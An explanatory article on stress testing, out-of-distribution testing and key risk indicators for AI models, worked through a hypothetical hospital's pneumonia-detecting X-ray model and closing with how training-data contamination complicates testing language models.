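# Stress and out-of-distribution testing of AI models: setting targets for key risk indicators and acting when they are missed

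## What stress tests, out-of-distribution tests and risk indicators are

Developers usually test an AI model on data set aside at random from the same collection as its training data. Stress tests and out-of-distribution tests measure the model under harder or less familiar conditions, such as different equipment, different users or unusual cases. Organisations that run these tests also decide in advance how well the model must do, watch for signs that its use is becoming riskier, and decide who must act when a result is not good enough. The practice covers predictive models, such as models that score credit or read medical images, as well as language models and agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools).

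A hypothetical hospital uses a model that reads 200 chest X-rays a day and flags those that suggest pneumonia. About 20 of the 200 show pneumonia, and the hospital has decided that the model may miss at most 5% of those cases, or one a day on average. The developers built and tested the model on images from fixed scanners. Since then, the wards have started using portable bedside machines, which now produce 8% of the images, or 16 a day. A new scanner is also about to arrive. The model has not changed, but nobody can be sure that it still performs as well as it did in its original tests.

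### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to build a model and the data the model meets in use. Write $x$ for an image, $y$ for whether the patient has pneumonia, and $p(x, y)$ for how often each pairing of the two turns up. The pairing splits in two ways:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes several standard kinds of shift as a change in one of these factors while the factor paired with it stays the same.

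In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes but $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. If the hospital's patients grow older, the model receives more images of elderly lungs, but any given image is as likely to mean pneumonia as it was before. The portable machines change the inputs in another way, because they produce a different image of the same chest. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) separates the two cases by adding a third quantity, the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly. A population shift changes the mix of anatomies, while an acquisition shift changes how an anatomy becomes an image, through the scanner, resolution, contrast or protocol. If the label comes from reading the image, a good model still works on a new population as long as the training data covered that population's range. A new scanner usually requires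 adjusting the images, for example by aligning them and evening out their brightness.

The frequency of the condition can also change. This shift in $p(y)$ is called label shift or prevalence shift. In a bad winter, 40 of the 200 daily images might show pneumonia. If the disease looks the same as before, the model still misses 5% of cases, but that now means two missed patients a day instead of one. Differences between real sites can be far larger. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 cases in the test set from Duke were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in a third collection.

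Concept shift is a change in $p(y \mid x)$, the relation between input and outcome. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy, after which an applicant with the same income and record may no longer carry the same risk. Similarly, radiologists might adopt a stricter definition of pneumonia, so that an image they would once have labelled positive now counts as negative. Castro and colleagues see no clear general solution to this kind of change other than relabelling data, which is slow.

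A change in the mix of subgroups is easy to overlook because the overall result is a weighted average. In an extreme case, portable images might account for 8% of pneumonia cases, and a model might miss half of those and 1% of the rest. Its overall miss rate would be 4.9%, within the hospital's 5% limit. If the portable share doubled to 16%, the model would miss 8.8% of cases, even though its miss rate for each type of image stayed the same.

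The last category is wholly new inputs, which are unlike anything in the development data, such as a child's X-ray for a model developed only on adults. Castro and colleagues state that there are no guarantees about performance on kinds of variation missing from the training data. The hospital's new scanner may produce such inputs, or its images may be close to the old ones, and only a test can show which.

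In practice, several things tend to change at once. Staff take portable machines to patients who are too ill to stand, so image quality, patients' ages and the frequency of pneumonia probably all change together. Castro and colleagues describe a hypothetical prostate-cancer model trained on images from a high-resolution research scanner, mostly of younger men, and then used in clinics with ordinary scanners. Such a model may wrongly learn that image quality itself predicts cancer. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), nobody can distinguish a covariate shift from a change in the frequency of the condition using the data alone. Somebody therefore has to ask the wards what they did differently, and Castro and colleagues' first recommendation is to reconstruct how people collected and labelled the data.

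A shift can also leave performance unchanged. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, took two public chest X-ray models and altered their input images in 30 ways, including blur, noise, rotation and changes of brightness. A monitor that tracked a compressed form of each model's internal representation of the images raised an alarm in 97% of cases, compared with 52% for a monitor that tracked the models' outputs. The team then ran six tests in which they changed the internal representations only in directions that have no effect on the final layer, so the outputs stayed the same. The first monitor still raised an alarm every time. Both models had fallen below the study's minimum for accuracy, so the percentages may not carry over to a good clinical model. The six false alarms do not depend on accuracy, because they follow from the way the models'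 final layer works.

### Stress tests and out-of-distribution tests

An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses data that differs in a known way from the data used to build the model. The test data should still be of a kind the model is meant to handle. Kew, in *How do I assess model robustness?*, gives the example of images from a different camera of the same brand. A stress test puts the model under difficult conditions to find where its performance breaks down.

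Either can occur without the other. Suppose radiologists select from the original fixed-scanner test images only the faint, early pneumonias that sit partly behind the heart. This is a stress test without OOD data, because the cases are hard but every image comes from the familiar source. If the hospital instead runs the model on a week of routine images from the new scanner, it is doing an OOD test without stress. Nobody has chosen hard cases, and the new images may even be sharper and easier to read than the old ones.

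Some researchers use "stress test" more broadly. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to three kinds of test. A stratified evaluation splits an ordinary test set by some feature, such as the patient's age, and compares the results. A shifted evaluation draws its test data from a new distribution, so it is an OOD test. A contrastive evaluation changes individual inputs in a way that shouldn't matter, such as erasing the text marker in the corner of an X-ray, and checks whether the output changes. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) uses the same three categories.

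D'Amour and colleagues trained models several times with the same data and method, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes a training run's chance elements. The resulting models did equally well on ordinary held-out data but performed differently on stress tests in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. A good result on an ordinary test therefore cannot show which of these models a developer has. If the hospital's supplier retrains the pneumonia model, the old version's stress results are weak evidence of how the new one will perform, even when the headline accuracy matches.

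Sometimes the fault is in the data, and every retrained version of the model would share it. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought were cancerous. The marks improved the model's results on the test set, but they may be absent when the model is used to help make the diagnosis.

### Terms for performance, risk and control

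Risk managers distinguish performance indicators, which measure what has happened, from risk indicators, which signal what may be coming. *Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk Management* (Beasley, Branson and Hancock, 2010) illustrates the difference with a company that sells on credit. The unpaid bills it wrote off last quarter are a performance indicator, since that money is already lost. The published accounts of its 25 largest customers can serve as a risk indicator, because they may show trouble while the company can still tighten its credit terms.

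Similarly, the hospital can't count the cases the model missed until it finds out which patients had pneumonia, and that can take days or weeks, but it can count the images from portable machines the same evening.

| Term | Meaning | In the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | The users, inputs, equipment, places and tasks for which an organisation has approved a model | Chest X-rays from the fixed scanners; the hospital must decide whether to add the portable machines and the new scanner |
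| Key performance indicator (KPI) | A measure of how well the model does its job | The share of pneumonia cases the model misses |
| Key risk indicator (KRI) | A measurable signal that the risk of harm is rising, often available before anyone can count the harm | The share of images from portable machines, now 8% |
| Key control indicator (KCI) | A measure of how well a safeguard works | The share of the model's errors that a second reader, a radiologist who checks the images, catches |
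| Risk tolerance | The amount of harm, stated as a frequency and severity, that the responsible body has decided not to exceed | How many patients a year may come to serious harm because of a missed pneumonia |
| Target | The value a KPI or KCI must reach | A miss rate of at most 5% |
| Amber limit | The KRI value that triggers an investigation | A portable share at which staff review recent portable images |
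| Red limit | The KRI value that triggers a required action | A higher share at which radiologists stop relying on the model for portable images |
| Shortfall | A KPI or KCI that misses its target, or a KRI that passes its red limit | A miss rate above 5% |
| Mitigation plan | A written commitment saying who will do what by when after a shortfall, and what result will close it | The head of radiology arranges full human reading of portable images by a set date, until a retrained model passes a new test |

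The target and the risk tolerance are easy to confuse. The 5% target concerns the model alone, whereas the tolerance concerns patients, and a safeguard stands between the two. The number of cases that slip past both the model and the second reader is

$$\text{cases} \times \text{miss rate} \times (1 - \text{share of misses the second reader catches}).$$

With 20 cases a day and a 5% miss rate, the first two terms give one missed case a day. How many of these misses affect patients depends on how many the second reader catches. The hospital can exceed its tolerance even when the model meets its target, if a tired second reader catches fewer misses or a winter epidemic raises the number of cases.

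Passing a limit differs from missing a target. If the portable share goes over its red limit, more patients now depend on a part of the model's performance that the original tests never covered. This does not show that the model is failing on those images, but the hospital has agreed beforehand that it is enough reason to act. If the share passes only its amber limit, someone must investigate, but there is no shortfall yet.

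### Where the practice comes from

Banks adopted much of this early because they already used models to score borrowers and price assets. *Model Validation* (2000), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, set out how banks should check their models. The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), since replaced by the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), asked for tests with extreme inputs and scenarios beyond ordinary expectations. Bankers also use "stress test" to mean an estimate of how a crisis would affect the bank's own finances, but for AI models the relevant meaning is a test of the model itself. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), a review of selected banks, reports that some tested their models on edge cases and on inputs outside the range of the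 training data.

The theory of shift came from machine-learning research. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced covariate shift in 2000, and Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues later named the wider family "dataset shift". Other researchers then built public test sets around particular shifts, for example by adding noise to the photographs in a standard image collection.

Risk indicators come from operational risk management, which deals with failures of a firm's people, processes and systems. The Institute of Operational Risk published a guide to them, *Key Risk Indicators*, in 2010. A month later, Beasley and colleagues recommended setting trigger levels and plans of action in advance. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers of the most capable general models later published safety frameworks, mostly without reference to this literature, as *A Frontier AI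 Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) observes. That paper proposes key risk indicators (KRIs) and key control indicators (KCIs) for such models.

### The order of the work

The tasks depend on one another, so their order matters. For instance, a team that sets a target after seeing the results tends to choose one the model has already met.

1. Write down the operating conditions and choose which changes and difficulties to test. The hospital would start with the portable machines and the new scanner.
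2. Build a test set for each chosen condition, with enough pneumonia cases in it to measure the miss rate.
3. Agree on the risk tolerance and derive the targets from it, before anyone runs a test.
4. Run the tests and judge each result against its target, allowing for chance. For this the hospital needs the upper confidence bound, the highest miss rate still compatible with the test results at a stated confidence, here 95% one-sided. A small test can produce a low miss rate by luck.
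5. Choose KRIs, set their amber and red limits, and track them along with the KPIs and KCIs once the model is in use.
6. When a shortfall occurs, limit the harm first and then write the mitigation plan, with a named person and a date for each action.
7. Test again, and close the shortfall only if the new result is the one the plan asked for.

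## Choosing the conditions to test and building the test sets

### Listing and ranking the conditions

A list of test conditions starts from the model's operating conditions. The hospital has approved its model for chest X-rays from the fixed scanners, but that description leaves out the expected mix of patients, the machine settings, the usual way radiographers position people, and the assumption that software passes each image to the model unchanged. The team should write down all of these conditions and ask how each could change over the next year. For a language model, the conditions would be users, languages, subjects and software tools.

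Shifts that others have encountered can suggest conditions to test. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets with natural shifts between cameras, hospitals, laboratory batches, demographic groups, countries, periods and users. Most of these shifts have a counterpart in a hospital.

Past failures also suggest conditions to test. The skin-cancer model that D'Amour and colleagues cite learned to rely on doctors' ink marks. On a chest X-ray, the equivalent might be a drain or a breathing tube, which staff insert because they already know the patient is ill. A model that relies on tubes would do badly on patients who have just arrived. The hospital can find more candidates by checking its own error log and calling other hospitals that use the same model.

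The team then ranks the candidates by how likely they are and how much harm they could do.

| What could change | How likely | Harm if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Wards use portable machines | Already happening, 16 images a day | Serious, because many of these patients are too ill to stand |
| A new scanner arrives | Certain | Could affect many patients from the first day |
| Patients move and the image blurs | Some images every day | Smaller for severe blur, which staff notice and correct, than for mild blur, which they may not |
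| A winter epidemic doubles the number of cases | Likely in some winters | Twice as many missed cases at the same miss rate |
| A child's X-ray reaches the model | Rare | Serious, but an automatic age check can stop it |

The last two rows don't need new test sets. If the disease looks the same in an epidemic, the hospital can calculate the extra missed cases, and blocking children's images takes less work than testing the model on them.

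Rough estimates are enough to decide which of the remaining conditions to test first. If one portable image in ten shows pneumonia, as in the hospital as a whole, the portable machines produce 1.6 cases a day. If the model misses 20% of these instead of 5%, as the team fears, it would miss 0.24 more cases a day, or about one every four days. Suppose the new scanner will take 100 images a day, 10 of them showing pneumonia, and the miss rate might rise from 5% to 10%. That would mean one extra missed case every two days. On these estimates the scanner matters more, even though the miss rate rises less on it. The hospital might still test the portable machines first, because a missed pneumonia is more dangerous in a patient who is already very ill.

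### What an ordinary test score leaves open

A supplier whose model has an excellent score on a large ordinary test still needs these stress tests, because many different models can get the same score, and the score does not show which of them the supplier has. D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification.

To measure the effect, they trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. On the ordinary test, the models had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the test photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Two models one standard deviation either side of that average would score about 17% and 22%. A buyer could not have told them apart beforehand, because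 differences in ordinary accuracy among the 50 models did not reliably predict which would do better on the pixelated photographs.

Larger models trained on more data had the same problem. The team took a model trained on 300 million images and ran the last stage of its training 30 times. The resulting models averaged 86.2% on the ordinary test, again with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. When the team sharply reduced the contrast of the photographs, the average fell to 46.2% and the standard deviation rose to 1.9 points.

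The closest case to the hospital's is a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The team made ten versions that differed only in the random starting values of the last training stage. They trained all ten on images from four types of camera and tested them on a fifth. The versions' scores varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test. A smaller test set (287 images against 3,712) would by itself make scores vary more, but a statistical test suggested that size did not explain the whole difference (p = 0.007). Two versions also gave equally reliable probabilities on the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones on the fifth. If a model flags images whose probability passes a fixed threshold, the same threshold would then catch a different share of cases.

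Some differences of this kind may be due to chance. In a similar experiment with ten skin-disease models, accuracy appeared to vary more within two skin types than it did overall. Random variation could easily explain the spread in one of them (p = 0.29), and the evidence of a real difference in the other was modest (p = 0.03).

Despite these results, a model with a good ordinary score may still work well on a new scanner, and some of the ten eye models may have worked well on the fifth camera. The hospital can find out whether its own model does only by testing that exact version on the conditions that matter.

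### Real data from another site, period or group

The most direct test uses images from the condition itself. In Koh and colleagues' collection, one dataset contains about 456,000 small images of tissue from five hospitals for training and testing models that find tumours. Developers train on images from some of the hospitals and test on images from another. A second dataset contains satellite images split by date and region, and developers test on later years than they trained on. One model identified land use in these images with 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. An average over all regions would have hidden this gap, so developers using this dataset usually report accuracy for the worst region.

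The hospital can copy both ideas. It should keep every image from the test condition, and every patient in the test set, out of the training data. It should also report results for the portable machines and the new scanner separately instead of combining them in one large test.

The main difficulties are waiting for enough cases and labelling the images. At 1.6 cases a day, collecting 100 pneumonia cases from the portable machines takes about nine weeks. Somebody must then establish the true diagnosis for every image without relying on the model's flag. The number of cases the hospital needs depends on how firm a conclusion it wants.

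Real data can also mislead because several things change at once. If the model misses more cases on portable images, the cause may be the machine, the patient's position or the illness itself. Matching can rule out some of these explanations. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) compared chest X-rays from two makes of scanner, selecting images so that both groups had the same mix of ages and share of pneumonia. This meant discarding a lot of data. One of the matched test sets contained 2,542 images, only 153 of them showing pneumonia, and the other contained 6,179 images with 121 cases. Matching also can't account for differences that weren't recorded, such as how ill the patients were.

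Published collections of real shifts are selective. Koh and colleagues deliberately chose shifts that substantially lower accuracy. They also list real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including changes of location in object recognition for self-driving cars and changes of time period in product review classification. Their ten datasets therefore show that a change of hospital or camera can lower accuracy, but not how often it does.

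### Altered images at graded severity

When the images a test needs do not exist yet, the easiest substitute is to alter images the hospital already has. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) made this approach standard with a test set called ImageNet-C. It applies 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, to the ordinary ImageNet test photographs, each at five levels of severity. The altered photographs did not need new labels, because blurring a photograph of a dog does not change what it shows.

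Some kinds of damage are harder to cope with than others, so the raw error rates are not comparable. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older classifier. Write $E_{s,c}^f$ for the share of images that model $f$ gets wrong under damage of type $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

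Suppose a model gets 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of foggy photographs wrong as the fog thickens, and AlexNet gets 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% wrong. The sums are 250 and 350, so the corruption error is 250/350, or 71%. The model looks much more robust than AlexNet.

But the model may simply be better at everything. The relative corruption error accounts for this by first subtracting each model's error on undamaged photographs. If that is 24% for the model and 44% for AlexNet, the model's five increases in error add up to 250 − 5 × 24 = 130, and AlexNet's to 350 − 5 × 44 = 130. The relative corruption error is therefore 100%, which means that fog adds as much error in total to the model as to AlexNet.

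ResNet-50's error on ordinary photographs was 23.9%, or 55% of AlexNet's 43.5%. On damaged photographs, its average error relative to AlexNet's was 77%, so its advantage was much smaller. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that relative robustness had hardly changed between the two generations of models.

A hospital can apply the same alteration at increasing severity and plot the model's miss rate at each level, without using AlexNet as a baseline. The plot shows where performance starts to break down, which an average over severities hides.

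Test results depend heavily on how severe the alterations are. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) used only the middle of the five severity levels for road scenes, because earlier researchers had found the lowest too weak and the highest too strong. Comparing the model with people can make the choice less arbitrary. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) checked whether each distortion changed human accuracy compared with undistorted images. Reducing the contrast to 50% did, while one mild distortion of the image's fine structure had no detectable effect.

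Training can also make a test less informative. Developers often blur, rotate or brighten training images to make a model more robust, but a model trained on blurred images may pass a blur test without being any better prepared for a new scanner. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged developers from training on the types of damage used in the test and asked them to disclose it if they had. *LAION-C* (2025) notes that the older public test sets have also become less challenging for models trained on enormous collections of web images.

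### Images generated to change one cause

Stammel and colleagues tried to make chest X-rays look as if a different scanner had recorded them, which blurring or brightening an image does not do. They used a generative model, a neural network that produces images, and trained it on X-rays labelled with the make of scanner and the patient's recorded sex. To alter an X-ray, the model converts it into a set of internal values, replaces the scanner label with another, and turns the same values back into an image. If this works, the new image, called a counterfactual, shows the same chest as the other scanner would have recorded it and keeps the original's diagnosis.

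The team checked the method against real shifts. They took adult images from PadChest, a public collection of more than 160,000 chest X-rays, and trained models to detect pneumonia using images from only one make of scanner or only one sex. They then tested each model on real images from the other group, on generated images, and on images with five simple alterations: changes of brightness, contrast, sharpness and gamma (which mainly affects the mid-tones), and blur. In each case they measured how much performance changed from the ordinary test. They repeated the experiment with mammograms from the EMBED collection, this time training models to classify breast density.

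The table compares the predicted changes with the real ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together.

| Real shift | Correlation, generated images | Correlation, best simple alteration | Generated images predicted the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, other scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% of models |
| Chest X-rays, other sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
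| Chest X-rays, both at once | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mammograms, other scanners | 0.69 | lower | 96% |

Performance fell substantially on real images from one make of chest scanner, and tests using simple alterations consistently underestimated the drop. Performance improved on real images from the other make, which the simple alterations failed to predict. Real images are therefore much more useful to a hospital deciding whether a new scanner threatens performance.

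The 0.93 is less useful for choosing which model to buy. The 18 models in the scanner experiment form 153 pairs, and the study's rank agreement (Kendall's tau of 0.49) implies that about 114 of those pairs were in the same order on generated and real images. Nine models were tested on one make of scanner and nine on the other. If every model lost performance on the first make and gained on the second, as the results suggest, the 81 pairs that span the two makes would agree for that reason alone. Only 33 of the other 72 pairs would then agree, about what guessing would achieve. Rank agreement was higher for the change of sex (0.70) and for the combined change (0.83).

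The results for mammograms were also mixed. Generated images predicted the effect of one scanner very closely. On another, they underestimated the drop in performance and were only slightly more accurate than the simple alterations. On the third, where performance changed little, every simple alteration was slightly more accurate than the generated images.

The method saves labelling but still requires data. Stammel and colleagues trained the generator on images from both the original and target scanners, so the hospital could not use the method until the target scanner, or one like it, had produced images somewhere. The hospital would also need people who can train the generator. The study covered only X-rays taken from back to front, the usual way for a patient who can stand, whereas staff usually take bedside images from front to back. Radiologists have not yet evaluated the generated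 images. If the generator smooths away a faint patch of pneumonia, the test will count a miss even though the model was right not to flag the image.

### Searching for weak subgroups

These tests cover only conditions that somebody thought of. Searching for what the model's errors have in common may reveal others, such as a high miss rate among older women on one ward. In the simplest form of search, an analyst splits the labelled test images by everything the hospital records, such as age, sex, ward and machine, and by combinations of these, then sorts the groups by miss rate. Software such as Slice Finder automates this, and the search takes little extra work once the labels exist.

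Searching many groups for high miss rates can also turn up problems that don't exist. Suppose the model's true miss rate is 5% in every group, and the analyst looks at 40 groups with 20 cases of pneumonia in each. The chance that a given group has four or more misses, an apparent miss rate of at least 20%, is only 1.6%, but the chance that at least one of the 40 does is 47%. The remedy is to search one half of the data and check any suspicious group in the other half.

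The hospital may not have recorded the feature that matters. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a search that needs no recorded features. It looks for a set of images on which the models that score higher on the ordinary test score lower, which is more specific than a high error rate. Such a set suggests that the better models owe part of their success to a shortcut that fails on those images.

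For chest X-rays, the team trained 1,800 models on four public collections to tell whether an image shows an abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth collection. Across all these images, models with higher ordinary accuracy did better on the new collection, with a correlation of 0.86. But the search found 55,000 images, 77% of the total, on which the correlation was −0.60. Models that improved overall did worse on patients with conditions of the lining around the lungs and on patients with an enlarged outline of the heart and central chest.

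This pattern is worth taking seriously for two reasons, even though a computer choosing freely among 71,433 images might be expected to find almost any pattern. First, the team used one set of models to choose the images and a different set to confirm the result. Second, the search was less successful in a collection of photographs, paintings and sketches, where it found a clearly negative correlation in only 250 of 3,929 images. The selected images were also not simply the hardest ones, since the images that models most often got wrong produced a correlation near zero.

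Few hospitals could train 1,800 models, and some other datasets needed up to 4,200. The search also returns a list of images without an explanation. The team could compare the chest X-rays with patients' records. For other collections, they asked AI models to describe what the selected images had in common, but the answers were unreliable. A supplier or a public research group is better placed to run this search and publish the results.

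### Whether artificial shifts predict real ones

Altering existing images can save months of collecting new ones, but the test is useful only if models that cope with the alterations also cope with real changes. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, examined whether they do by testing 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions.

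They first had to separate robustness from general quality. Imagine that one model's accuracy falls from 80% on ordinary photographs to 75% on new ones, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second still scores higher on the new photographs, but it has lost far more. Taori and colleagues compared each model with what its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

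Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the ordinary test, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new one, and $\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1)$ is the new-test accuracy typical of standard models with ordinary accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_1$. Effective robustness, $\rho$, is the difference $\mathrm{acc}_2 - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1)$. If standard models with 80% ordinary accuracy typically score 70% on the new photographs, and those with 90% score 80%, the first model has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second has −4.

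The real shift was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that other researchers collected by repeating the original procedure. Effective robustness on it had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to artificial damage, and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks, in which a computer searches for tiny changes that fool the model. Some types of damage, including blur and changes of brightness, were better predictors than others, but none worked consistently across the real shifts. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) then introduced a method for choosing types of damage, and the types it selected predicted robustness to real changes better than the existing test sets did.

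In 2025, Agnihotri and colleagues reached the more favourable conclusion that artificially damaged images are a reliable substitute for images taken in real bad conditions. They studied models that label every part of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The models' scores on the damaged images had an average correlation of 0.76 with their scores on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

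Their results for particular conditions varied much more. Artificial snow predicted performance in real snow well (0.87), although the two look different to a person. Artificial fog predicted performance in real fog poorly (0.35), and less well than artificial frost did (0.68). Changes in brightness also predicted performance at night poorly (0.27). So an alteration that looks like the real condition is not necessarily the best test for it.

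The two teams disagree about the average largely because they compared different things. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores, and a generally better model will tend to score higher on both kinds of image. Taori and colleagues removed the part that ordinary accuracy explains and found little remaining correlation. Stammel and colleagues also measured changes from the ordinary test instead of raw scores, and they too found that simple alterations were weak predictors. The change is what matters to the hospital, because it already knows how the model does on the fixed scanners and wants to know how much worse it will do elsewhere. A good result on blurred images is therefore poor evidence that the model is safe to use on the new scanner, although a bad result still reveals a weakness to blur.

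### Whether ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

Another shortcut would be to skip these tests and buy the most accurate model. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) gave this idea its strongest support in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on ordinary and OOD data. For many shifts, the results fell close to a straight line after the scores were rescaled. On satellite images from later years, for example, the line accounted for 98% of the variation among 162 models. Changing a model's design or the amount of training data moved it along the line but rarely off it.

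This result and the experiments with 50 nearly identical models can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Miller and colleagues compared good models with much worse ones, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models with the same ordinary accuracy. A line can fit a wide range of models closely even if models with similar ordinary accuracy perform differently under changed conditions.

On medical images, accuracy on familiar data can be a poor guide to accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues trained models on tissue images and tested them on a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of chance, to 95% on the new one. The wide variation remained when they averaged ten training runs of each type of model. They attributed the shift between hospitals largely to differences in how hospitals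 stain and photograph tissue, which is similar to a change of scanner.

Later work gives reasons to distrust the line even where it appears. In their search of chest X-rays, Salaudeen and colleagues found that a test set can show a strong positive correlation overall but a negative one over most of its images. The pattern did not appear when they tested general vision-language models, which handle both images and text, on the selected images. They do not regard this as a sign of robustness, because the models had no training on the specific collections. All the images may therefore have been equally unfamiliar to the models, or all may already have been in the web data used to train them.

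Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute the line to the choice of test data. A model that relies on a shortcut does badly only when the shortcut stops working, and most leading OOD test sets do not include such a change. In the skin-cancer example, photographs from a second clinic would not expose the shortcut if doctors there also drew ink marks, so a useful test set needs photographs without the marks. The paper recommends looking for events that break old patterns, such as a pandemic.

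Even a perfect line would be of little use to this hospital, because finding the line for the new scanner requires testing many models on labelled images from that scanner. Anyone with those images could test the hospital's own model on them directly.

### A test matrix for the X-ray model

The hospital settles on six tests.

| Test | Images | Kind of test | What the result tells the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
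| Fixed scanners | Recent routine images from patients who are not in the training data | Ordinary | The baseline for the other five |
| New scanner | Routine images from another hospital that uses the same scanner, then from the hospital's own | OOD | How well the model reads images from this scanner |
| Portable machines | Every bedside image over a set period | OOD | The combined effect of the machine, the patient's position and more serious illness |
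| Mild blur | Fixed-scanner images, blurred too little to affect radiologists' accuracy | Stress | Whether the model fails on images that look fine to staff |
| Moderate blur | The same images, blurred until radiologists start to make more mistakes | Stress | Whether the model gets worse faster than people do |
| Severe blur | The same images, blurred until a radiographer would repeat the X-ray | Stress | How badly the model fails if nobody repeats it |

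The mild level may matter most, because staff will usually repeat a badly blurred X-ray but have no reason to repeat one they can read easily.

The three blur tests use the same patients as the baseline, so any difference in the miss rate comes from the blur. The portable test uses different patients, so the hospital has to interpret its result alongside those of the other tests. If the model does badly on portable images but not on moderately blurred ones, movement is probably not the main cause, and the team should look at the patients' position and how ill they are. Splitting the portable results by age and ward may help, but the team has to remember that small groups easily produce false alarms.

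The new scanner requires two rounds of testing. The first uses images from another hospital, which are available before the scanner arrives but come from different patients and staff. Good results justify a trial in which radiologists read every image from the new scanner without using the model. The images and readings from that trial then become the hospital's own test set for the second round.

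In all six tests, two radiologists label the images using the same definition of pneumonia and without seeing the model's output. Otherwise, a difference between rows might only reflect a difference in labelling. The hospital also asks the supplier whether the model trained on blurred images, records which version of the model it tested, and keeps the test images to itself so the supplier cannot train on them later.

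Combining three types of machine with four levels of blur, including no blur, would give twelve tests. Portable images already contain some real blur, so the hospital starts with six tests and will add a combination only if a result justifies it.

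## Testing language models and agents under unfamiliar conditions

The hospital can find out how its OOD test images differ from the training data by asking its supplier which scanners produced the training images. Users of large language models usually can't make this comparison, because developers train the models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and mostly don't disclose what it contained. Someone who writes an unusual test question therefore can't rule out that the training data included a very similar one.

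### When nobody outside knows the training data

Outsiders sometimes try to work out what a model was trained on. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) tested whether models could tell original paragraphs from paraphrases, using 13,962 paragraphs from 34 technical books, some of them behind a paywall. On the paywalled text, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.54 and GPT-4o mini 0.56, where 0.5 is chance, while the larger GPT-4o recognised far more. Rosenblat and colleagues call their results preliminary. A score near chance is weak evidence that a text was absent from the training data, because a small model may retain less of what it was trained on.

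A model's output sometimes suggests that its training data included material from a test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes puzzle tests for AI, stores the coloured grids in its older tests as numbers. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt didn't name the test or explain which number stood for which colour, but the model's written reasoning used the correct colours. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that the training data contained a lot of material from these tests (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). It also describes how a developer could generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them, which would make the official test puzzles familiar to the model even though they remained secret.

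Testers therefore use substitutes for a known difference from the training data, the simplest being material created after the model's training ended. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) builds private tests from recent scientific papers to estimate how much public test scores overstate models' ability. The date guarantees only that the exact text is new, since a recent paper may repeat a familiar argument. Such tests also become outdated as soon as a developer releases a model with more recent training data.

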